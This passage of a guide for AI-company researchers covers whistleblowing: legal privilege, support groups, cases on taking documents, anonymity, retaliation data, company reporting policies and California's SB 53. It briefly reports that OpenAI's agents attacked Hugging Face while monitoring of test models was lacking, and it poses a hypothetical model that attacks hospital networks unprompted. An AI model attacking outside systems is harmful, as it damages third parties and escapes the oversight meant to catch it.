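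Rakoff's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it is a strong reason not to ask a commercial chatbot whether to report one's employer. A researcher who works for the company that runs the chatbot would also be leaving a record of her concerns on her employer's computers. Delphine Halgand-Mishra, who directs The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, warns in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the chat logs.

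Privilege protects the researcher's conversation with her lawyer, but not the facts they discuss. The company's lawyers can question her under oath about the test results she saw, though not about what she told her lawyer. Giving her lawyer a company file doesn't make the file privileged.

At a first meeting with a lawyer, a researcher can describe her job, the kind of danger and the agreements she has signed, without giving scores or methods. The lawyer can then tell her whether the company may have broken a law, and so whether the federal trade-secret immunity is likely to cover what she says next. The lawyer may also be able to approach an authority without naming her.

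Legal fees in a retaliation case commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to *Get help with your legal fees*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit for employees of AI companies. A first consultation costs far less, and several organisations offer one free. AIWI thinks most insiders seek support far too late.

### Asking for help without revealing secrets

A researcher who is unsure whether what she has seen is alarming or routine can use AIWI's *Third Opinion* service. She submits a question through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, without naming herself or her company. AIWI's staff help her reword it, find independent experts and pass back their answers. The experts must agree to keep the exchange confidential, although they may draw on the question in their own research. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

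AIWI doesn't want confidential information in the question. It asks users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague reading the question could tell where it came from. In AIWI's example, an employee worries that his company doesn't publish its test results. Without saying so, he asks what should determine whether a developer publishes such results, and what leading companies have done in the past.

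Capability jumps are on AIWI's list of topics. A researcher could ask which safeguards a developer should have before letting a model with strong hacking skills write code on its systems. But she would reveal too much by asking whether it is normal for a score on a particular test to double between two snapshots, because only a few people might know that this had happened.

In AIWI's example, Third Opinion's answers take about three weeks to gather, which is too long if the model goes into internal use on Monday. An expert who sees only a general question can't check whether the researcher has misread a result. AIWI refers people to other organisations for legally privileged conversations, so the researcher shouldn't assume that her exchange with Third Opinion is privileged.

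Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, tries to help people who don't know whether colleagues share their concern. Its encrypted *Psst Safe* works as an "information escrow". A worker can ask Psst's lawyers to do nothing with her information unless someone else raises a similar concern. According to TIME, the lawyers then put the two in touch if both agree. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, wants to overcome what she calls the "first mover problem", in which several insiders are worried but none wants to speak first.

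The escrow lets colleagues pool their judgement, which is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. But it brings together only people who are worried, leaving out those who saw the same evidence and found nothing wrong. And if only five people know about a result and one of them contacts Psst, a second may never do so. The service is also fairly small. Gibson told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year. One came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security. Psst helped him find an employment lawyer for his lawsuit against Meta, at no cost to him.

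The comparison below draws on AIWI's guide to legal fees, *Psst.org* and *LASST*, and on The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers*. Information on the National Whistleblower Center comes from Whistleblower Network News.

| Organisation | What it offers | Whom it helps | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psst | Free legal, strategic and media advice; possible grants for legal costs, living expenses, security and mental health care | Current and former technology workers worldwide | Chooses cases individually |
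| The Signals Network | Legal advice, psychological support, security advice, media help and grants | Whistleblowers in many industries, in the United States and abroad | Doesn't represent anyone until both sides have signed an agreement |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Free legal advice; grants for legal costs, including technical experts and responses to subpoenas | AI insiders with legal issues in the United States, and people who support them, such as relatives and journalists | Doesn't pay for living expenses, security or mental health care |
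| National Whistleblower Center | Reviews requests and refers some of them to participating law firms | Whistleblowers looking for a lawyer | A request doesn't guarantee a lawyer, so applicants should keep looking |

None of these organisations promises to take a case, and a researcher shouldn't report on the assumption that one of them will support her financially. Psst asks people not to attach documents to a first message, and AIWI says The Signals Network asks the same. LASST asks people to leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality. The Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation, doesn't accept documents with an application. These rules protect both the researcher and the organisation, because at that stage nobody has determined whether she may lawfully share the material.

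### Recording evidence without taking it

The simplest evidence a researcher can prepare is a dated chronology of what she saw, whom she told and how they replied. An entry might read, "12 May: told my team leader that nobody monitors the tool-use training runs. He said security would look at it in June." She should write entries soon after the events and separate what she saw from what a colleague told her. She should never alter or delete the company's records to support her account.

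Even that short entry contains company information, so she should ask a lawyer early what to write down and where to keep it. Rakoff contrasted Heppner's chatbot documents with confidential notes that a client prepares to share with an attorney. A chronology written for her lawyer, and shown to nobody else, therefore has a better claim to privilege than a diary she might later give to a friend. She shouldn't keep it on a work computer, where her employer may be able to read it.

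She can also note where the company keeps the important records. An investigator who knows the name of a test, the date of the run and the team that holds the results can demand those records from the company. California's attorney general could have used such notes when he subpoenaed OpenAI. But the company may delete a record before anyone asks for it. If the researcher fears this, her lawyer can ask an authority to order the company to preserve it.

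American courts have considered several cases in which employees took company documents. Kathleen Niswander, a claims adjuster at the Cincinnati Insurance Company, had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay, and her lawyers asked her for any documents that might help. She sent them, among other things, claim files containing policyholders' personal information. She admitted that she had no documents to support an equal-pay claim, but she hoped the files would remind her of times she believed her supervisor had retaliated against her. Her lawyers passed the files to the company's lawyers as part of the case, and the company fired her.

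Judge Ronald Gilman (2008), in *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company*, wrote the federal appeals court's decision upholding the dismissal. The court asked whether she had acted reasonably, and considered six things:

1. how she had obtained the documents;
2. to whom she gave them;
3. how confidential they were and how relevant to her complaint;
4. why she handed them over;
5. what the company's privacy policy covered; and
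6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Only the first two even arguably favoured her, according to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008). She had the files for her work and gave them only to her lawyers. Gilman wrote that the analysis would have been different if she had reasonably believed that the files supported her pay claim. He worried that too much protection would encourage employees to steal documents as "potential future ammunition", while too little would give employers an excuse to fire people who complain. The lower court did reject the company's claim that she had wrongfully taken its property, and the company didn't appeal.

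Joyce Quinlan, a senior human resources executive at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, did better in New Jersey. She believed the company had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman, and she copied more than 1,800 pages for her lawyers. Later she received a performance appraisal of the man who got the job, in the course of her work, and copied that too. Her lawyers used it to question him, and the company fired her. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers with Little Protection* (2010) reports that a jury awarded her more than $4.5 million in compensation and the same again in punitive damages on her promotion and retaliation claims. The state's Supreme Court voted five to two to reinstate the retaliation verdict.

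Quinlan's victory doesn't mean that employees may copy whatever they like. The law didn't protect her copying, so Curtiss-Wright could have fired her for it. But Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim* explains that the company could not lawfully fire her for her lawyers' use of the appraisal in the case. Proskauer, a law firm writing for employers, complained that this left companies with little guidance. Employees have little guidance too, because a jury may have to decide which act was the real reason for a dismissal.

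The New Jersey court listed seven factors of its own. Under one of them, a document that reveals trade secrets counts against the employee. It helps her if the document would probably have been destroyed otherwise. But even a good argument under these factors may not prevent a prosecution. In a 2015 case, a New Jersey school board employee named Saavedra faced charges of theft and official misconduct after taking documents for a lawsuit. HRMA-NJ's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* (2015) reports that the same court refused to dismiss the indictment because *Quinlan* was a civil case and didn't control a criminal one.

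These cases were about discrimination at work, and a court might weigh a warning of mass deaths differently. But a frontier developer's files may be worth far more to a thief than an insurer's. A researcher is in the best position if she came across the result in her normal work and has only described it to her lawyer, and in a much worse one if she searched folders she had no reason to open. Workforce gives the example of *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to protect an employee who had rifled through his boss's desk after being denied a promotion.

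### Why anonymity is weak in a small group

An anonymous report can still identify its author. Suppose that 300 employees know that a new model is much better at writing code, 12 have seen its results on a biological weapons test, and eight know that nobody monitors certain training runs. A report that mentions all three facts could have come only from the few people in all three groups. The company can find them by checking who had access, without tracing messages.

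Some companies try to identify journalists' sources. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a customised version of ChatGPT to compare news articles based on leaks with internal messages and documents and find out which employees had access to the information. Meta fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. Companies are also increasingly dividing information so that fewer people have access to all of it.

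A researcher can make herself harder to identify by leaving out details, but an investigator then has less to work with. A confidential report is often a reasonable compromise. The authority or her lawyer knows who she is and can ask her questions, but agrees not to identify her to the company. Her managers may still guess that she made the report if, for example, a regulator asks for one obscure record a week after she objected to it in a meeting.

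Anonymity can also make it harder to prove retaliation. According to Gilman's opinion, the discrimination law in Niswander's case required an employee to show, among other things, that her employer knew about her protected activity. A company that fires an anonymous whistleblower can say it didn't know she had made the report. Her lawyer can keep dated proof that she made it, but she would still need evidence that her managers knew or suspected.

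### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, covering 15 industries. They sampled the cases from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, and spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the facts were unclear, they gave a range. The lower figure counts only the confirmed cases, and the upper one also counts all the unclear ones.

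| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | at least 87% |
| Also seemed to hold a grudge | at least 33% |
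| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | at least 83% |

All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. Whistleblowers have an interest in making their motives look good, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts. They also had the impression that many whistleblowers were highly distressed. They cite a separate study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

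The sample's bias towards famous successes probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous, because stories about named people are easier to publicise. The bias's effect on the retaliation figure is less clear. Punishment makes a story more newsworthy, which would raise the figure, but employees whose companies silenced them completely never appear on the lists, which would lower it. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

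Beri and Baker made ten recommendations to governments that might set up an AI whistleblower office. They said the government should pay whistleblowers a large share of any sanction, and set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law. It should forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. The office should accept anonymous tips and secure its computers well enough to protect the people who send them. It also needs enough staff and money, publicity, visible signs that it is effective, and possibly a body to advise people who haven't decided whether to report.

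The recommendation on staffing has strong support. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, and critics say the team that sorts its tips is far too small. Rewards would be harder to get right for AI. SB 53 offers none. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of the $1 million maximum fine, they would receive $300,000 per violation, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity.

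AIWI has collected cases from AI and technology companies. Its staff identified more than 70 and had published 22 by March 2026, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. The named cases involve product safety or the suppression of knowledge about AI risks:

- Kokotajlo and other signatories of the 2024 open letter spoke about AI risks and secrecy at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The equity he risked was 85% of his family's net worth.
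- Frances Haugen disclosed documents about harm from Facebook's algorithms. Her testimony influenced European and British law, and she later founded a nonprofit.
- Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, which Google then abandoned.
- Timnit Gebru raised concerns about large language models at Google. By AIWI's account, executives blocked her research and pushed her out.
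- Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual content. Microsoft improved some safety features, and he still works there.
- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI describes him as still unemployed.

The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all became public through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Some insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and others said that xAI's Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. Engineers at Anthropic were worried about a Pentagon request to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The complaint about OpenAI's tests is the closest to a warning about a capability jump, and none of the six named whistleblowers reported such a jump.

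AIWI says every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted no attention would have been hard to find. It also relied on public information and didn't ask the companies for their side.

A researcher can't estimate her own risk of retaliation from either collection, because nobody knows how many people made similar reports without becoming known. Suppose 1,000 employees report a concern and their employers punish 100 of them. If 20 of those 100 become famous, along with ten who weren't punished, the retaliation rate among the famous cases is 67%, although the true rate is 10%. The risk also depends on what someone discloses and to whom. Haugen disclosed tens of thousands of documents and later founded a nonprofit, whereas UL fired and sued Joshua Callington after he gave documents to a newspaper.

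Better data would need to include people who reported quietly and people who decided not to report. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey that asks staff at six AI developers what stops them from speaking up. It should provide some data on the second group, although employees who choose to answer may be more worried than their colleagues.

### What AI staff stand to lose

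Unvested equity is often the largest sum at risk. An employee with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years loses $3 million if the company dismisses her after one year. She should check her vesting dates and the rules for selling shares before she reports, but waiting for the next vesting date may be hard to justify if the danger is immediate.

A foreign researcher who is dismissed can also lose her right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. A retaliation case can last for years, so a win may come too late to help. She may need an immigration lawyer as well as an employment lawyer. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help law enforcement.

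Only a few companies train frontier models, and their staff tend to know one another. A manager who considers a researcher disloyal can damage her job prospects with one phone call, and she may never find out. But a public warning doesn't always end a career in the industry. William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter and testified to the Senate about AI oversight, now works at Anthropic, according to AIWI.

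Many researchers also have partners in the same industry. If a researcher and her partner both work for the company she reports, the household could lose two salaries, and managers may suspect the partner of helping her. If the partner works for a competitor, telling them about the new model could disclose a trade secret. She can discuss the family's savings and the possibility of losing her job without explaining what the model can do.

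## Raising the concern inside the company

A researcher who has checked her facts and taken advice can usually raise the concern with someone inside the company first. The company can stop a training run the same day, whereas an outside authority would first have to investigate.

### From a manager to the board

A researcher's manager can repeat a test, limit who uses the model or take the problem to someone more senior. OpenAI prefers to handle safety concerns through ordinary discussion because judging them takes a lot of context, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to escalate problems promptly. But a manager who has promised the model by a certain date has a reason to put off adding a missing safeguard. A short email after the conversation, stating the danger and the decision she wants, makes the problem harder to forget and gives her a dated record.

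The head of the safety team knows the company's defences better. He may be able to explain why an alarming score matters less than it seems, or get a safeguard built. But he may also have designed the safeguards or approved the tests that the researcher thinks are inadequate, and he may have the power only to advise the executives who decide.

Some companies have an officer in charge of the safety framework. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI published *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The officer can take up a report that the company has departed from the framework, but is less use to a researcher who thinks the framework is too weak. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a large personal stake in its success. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to the president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother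 Dario is the chief executive. Neither she nor Kaplan is an ideal recipient for a complaint about Dario.

A hotline creates a record outside the researcher's team and gets her report to someone who can investigate, but it can't change anything by itself. OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets the compliance team ask the reporter questions without learning who she is. That team may have to question decisions by executives who control its budget. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found the policy unclear about how independent the team was, and relayed a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

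The board of directors can order executives to keep a model out of use and replace them if they refuse. But directors often own shares, the chief executive may sit on the board, and directors depend on managers for most of what they know. At OpenAI, Compliance may refer a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found nothing in the policy that lets an employee who disagrees with Compliance go to the committee directly.

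Boards can also get information by hiring an outside firm to check whether the company follows its safety framework, as Anthropic has committed to do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that employees may tell such reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. The reviewer would generally give the board a detailed report, so what a researcher says in an interview could reach the directors without passing through her manager. However, staff may censor themselves in these interviews, and an annual review doesn't help with a model that goes into use next week.

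### What the companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then data on how well their reporting channels worked. Only OpenAI had already published its policy, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The campaign's announcement, *Call on AI Companies*, quotes an insider who didn't know the procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another thought that using them was more likely to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" than dismissal. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

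Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. At that time, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published only fragments of their policies or nothing at all. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version. The comparison below uses OpenAI's text and AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the policy | Everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
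| Which concerns count | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through a service called NAVEX |
| Who handles a safety report | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |

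A capability jump falls within OpenAI's policy, whose examples of safety concerns include "emerging risk from new model capabilities" and insufficient safeguards. But OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, in ordinary circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over.

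OpenAI also doesn't regard a safety review as a formal investigation. Its purpose is to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. A review can therefore end with Compliance telling the researcher that the executives knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. If she suspects that the company has broken a law or intentionally broken its own AI safety policy, she should say so explicitly, because OpenAI classes both as misconduct. She would then have a stronger claim to an investigation and to the 30-day update.

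Under OpenAI's policy, staff are "always free" to report to an outside authority and needn't tell the company first. The policy names Congress and the California attorney general among these authorities. Journalists and private safety organisations don't qualify, and unauthorised disclosure to third parties counts as misconduct.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the older policy and found that the new policy met eight of them at least partly. It called the new policy the most comprehensive any frontier developer had published. But AIWI also warned that an American company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, because employment contracts usually let the company dismiss staff at will. An employee can generally sue only under a statute or a promise that the company has made binding.

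Anthropic has other internal policies for misconduct unrelated to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which AIWI said were not yet public in December 2025. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches. A researcher who thinks a new model is dangerous even though the company is following its policy would therefore do better to start with the forum or her manager. Anthropic has also promised to monitor how well its anti-retaliation policy works, a commitment AIWI said no other frontier developer had publicly made. Publishing the results would let employees judge the channel by what happened to people who used it.

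Less is public about the other companies. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and did not explain why. Google's general Code of Conduct sets out reporting channels for employees and the extended workforce, and forbids retaliation. Google gave the institute more detail in a survey, including how it protects the confidentiality of people who report concerns.

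xAI's explanation, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), was that its policy applies only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason for secrecy, since someone considering a job there would also want to read it. The company still described the policy as non-public in the institute's November survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta had not published its policy by late January 2026, by AIWI's count.

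Microsoft was not among AIWI's six companies. Like Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, it is publicly traded, so federal law requires its board's audit committee to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, but not about dangerous models.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

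The company must then update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must give its officers and directors the reports and its responses. It doesn't have to give them to an officer or director she has accused of wrongdoing, as Luskin (2025) explains in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

How well the exception works depends on who runs the channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process without specifying who should operate it, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers or to an executive whom somebody later accuses. If that executive had already read the complaint, leaving him off the quarterly report wouldn't help much.

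These deadlines are too long for many capability jumps. If a researcher raises a concern on 2 January, the directors may not learn about it until they receive their quarterly report on 31 March. By then the company could have been using the model for three months. A researcher who needs a decision sooner has to ask for one and explain why it can't wait.

AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to monthly updates, quarterly reports or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice, and the statutory duties apply regardless of the policy. The policy lets all staff use the anonymous line, which AIWI took as a sign that OpenAI treats every employee as covered. A court might read the definition of a covered employee more narrowly.

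SB 53 also sets a lower bar for using the channel than for protection against retaliation. A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a danger or a breach, but to sue over retaliation she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it. Suppose an evaluator hears from a friend that a new model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. She sincerely believes it and reports it without opening a test log she already has, which shows that a faulty grading program produced that result. She has used the channel properly, but if her managers work out who she is and dismiss her, a court could find that she had no reasonable cause and reject her claim under SB 53.

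OpenAI's definition of good faith partly closes this gap, because it requires a reasonable belief from the start. It also covers many dangers too small for SB 53, since an employee only has to reasonably believe that a safety concern needs more attention. But she may have trouble enforcing OpenAI's promise in court.

Inside the company, SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A message to her team leader qualifies, but the same message to a colleague may not. California's general whistleblower law gives other employees similar protection when they report a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI warns that contractors generally fall outside both laws. A contractor can use OpenAI's hotline but might therefore have no Californian whistleblower claim if the company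 ended the contract because of the report.

SB 53 also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. The institute thinks companies will often be able to do so, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. OpenAI says it can't obtain the metadata that would reveal who sent a report through its Integrity Line. This protects a researcher from being traced, but a manager could still identify her if the report describes a test that only five people have run.

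### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo arguing that the company's protection against foreign spies was badly inadequate, and shared it with some board members after a security incident. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board, and had later told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending three outside researchers a planning document on safety, from which he had removed what he considered sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

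In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the law, argue that almost no employee can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation in this case, but the timing alone is weak evidence of it because someone in her job would raise objections often.

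OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said the company told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni said he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they believed they had acted within their roles while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. Wang still had access to an executive's inbox after asking the IT department to remove it. She accidentally opened a sensitive email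 and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three fired researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, the company denied firing people for raising concerns.

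Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch leads AIWI, so he is hardly neutral. A company can also give evaluators wide access while controlling which employees share what. But the criticism has force if the rules were unclear, as the three claim, because colleagues can't avoid a mistake if nobody will tell them what it was. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect its whistleblowers.

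Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide any of these disputes. Two of them were partly about what employees had shared with people outside the company. A researcher who plans to discuss a capability jump with a contracted evaluator can reduce the risk of a similar dispute by first getting written permission that specifies what she may share. OpenAI's promise about outside authorities wouldn't cover a conversation with METR, because METR is not a government body.

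### Whether to go inside first

The best reason to raise a concern internally first is that the company can act before anyone else understands the problem. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview in only 24 hours, and OpenAI paused work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. An internal report also keeps a working cyberattack or a training method among people already allowed to see it. The researcher may also avoid a false alarm by learning that the security team has isolated the model, or that the monitor she thought was missing is running under another name.

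But a researcher who reports internally may identify herself to the people best able to punish her. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme, in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both percentages described the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though the 75% covers only people who won awards and an employer can't punish someone for a report to the SEC that it never hears about.

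A researcher who reports only inside the company can also lose a legal claim. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, doesn't cover someone who never went to the SEC. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect internal reports of fraud at listed companies. A lawyer can tell her which law applies before she sends anything.

An internal report makes most sense when somebody with power probably doesn't know the facts. If a team leader has left a bad result out of a summary, one message to the head of safety may be enough. Reporting internally makes much less sense when the executives have read the result and already decided to proceed, or when the person the researcher suspects runs the reporting channel. California law doesn't require the researcher to report to the company first, and if the danger is urgent, she can report to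 a manager and an outside authority on the same day.

### How to tell that an internal report has failed

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard republished its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but the executives' reply did not address the danger the employees had raised.

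A researcher can make failure easier to recognise by asking for something specific by a date that depends on the danger, such as monitoring before the model gets access to the company's code on Monday. Her report has probably failed if:

- the date passes and she has neither the safeguard nor a reason for its absence;
- the people making the decision still haven't seen the test results;
- the company says it has fixed the problem, but she can see that the safeguard isn't working;
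- the person she accused is the one who closes the case; or
- her managers tell her to stop putting the concern in writing, or punish her for raising it.

Slow progress is harder to judge. A month may be reasonable if the security team has isolated the model while it builds a permanent fix, but it is far too long if 2,000 engineers are still using the model in the meantime.

A researcher's report hasn't necessarily failed if the company disagrees with it. The head of security may have read everything and know of another control that deals with the danger, in which case the researcher should check that control and be willing to change her mind. If the executives accept that the danger is real and go ahead anyway, another internal memo is unlikely to change their decision unless it goes to a board that hasn't seen the evidence.

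## Reporting to authorities in the United States

If executives accept that a danger is real and go ahead anyway, a researcher may need to turn to a public authority that can make them stop. Her legal protection depends on where she works, what she reports and which office she tells. The United States has no single whistleblower law for private industry, so she has to rely on a mixture of state laws and federal laws against fraud.

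| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Any government or law enforcement agency; some people inside the company | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General or a federal authority; some people inside the company | Court orders, legal fees |
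| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A public body; a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Much the same as in New York | A government agency; a supervisor, officer or director | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, limited damages and penalties |
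| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who report to the SEC in writing | A suspected violation of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of some of their contractors | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees |

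### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. It is an old law, but SB 53 made it much more useful to AI staff by giving developers new legal duties. An engineer on any team can now tell a state agency that her company is ignoring its published safety framework.

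California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) covers people whose job already includes reporting problems, such as safety evaluators. It also forbids a company to punish someone because it believes she made a report or may make one, so a company that fires the wrong person over an anonymous tip has still broken the law. A new employer may not punish someone for a report she made in an earlier job, although she would struggle to prove that a rival developer rejected her because of it.

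Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for being related to a whistleblower. The Institute for Law & AI criticised SB 53 for not protecting relatives, but because section 1102.5 already does, the omission matters mainly when the report describes a danger that breaks no law.

Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee who has violated the confidentiality of trade secrets. Suppose an evaluator tells a state official that her company has broken its framework, and attaches an unpublished training method. The federal immunity may protect her from a trade-secret lawsuit, but the company could argue that it could still dismiss her for disclosing the method. She would reply that a disclosure Congress permits can't be a violation. She could avoid this dispute by leaving the method out of her report.

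### What SB 53 adds

Under SB 53, a covered employee can also report a danger even if no law has been broken. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a practice note for Californian lawyers, lists "emergent capabilities" that could cause large-scale harm among the things she can report. Not every capability jump qualifies, however. A report that a model's hacking score has doubled doesn't describe a specific danger. Her position is much stronger if she can report that the model attacks hospital networks without human direction and will go into general internal use on Monday with nobody monitoring it.

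SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in two ways, and the difference affects which employees are covered. In the section requiring companies to report incidents, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In the Labor Code section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI quotes this broader definition and notes that anyone working on information security is arguably responsible for addressing the risk of such a theft. That reading would cover a large share of a developer's staff, while a narrow one would cover only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

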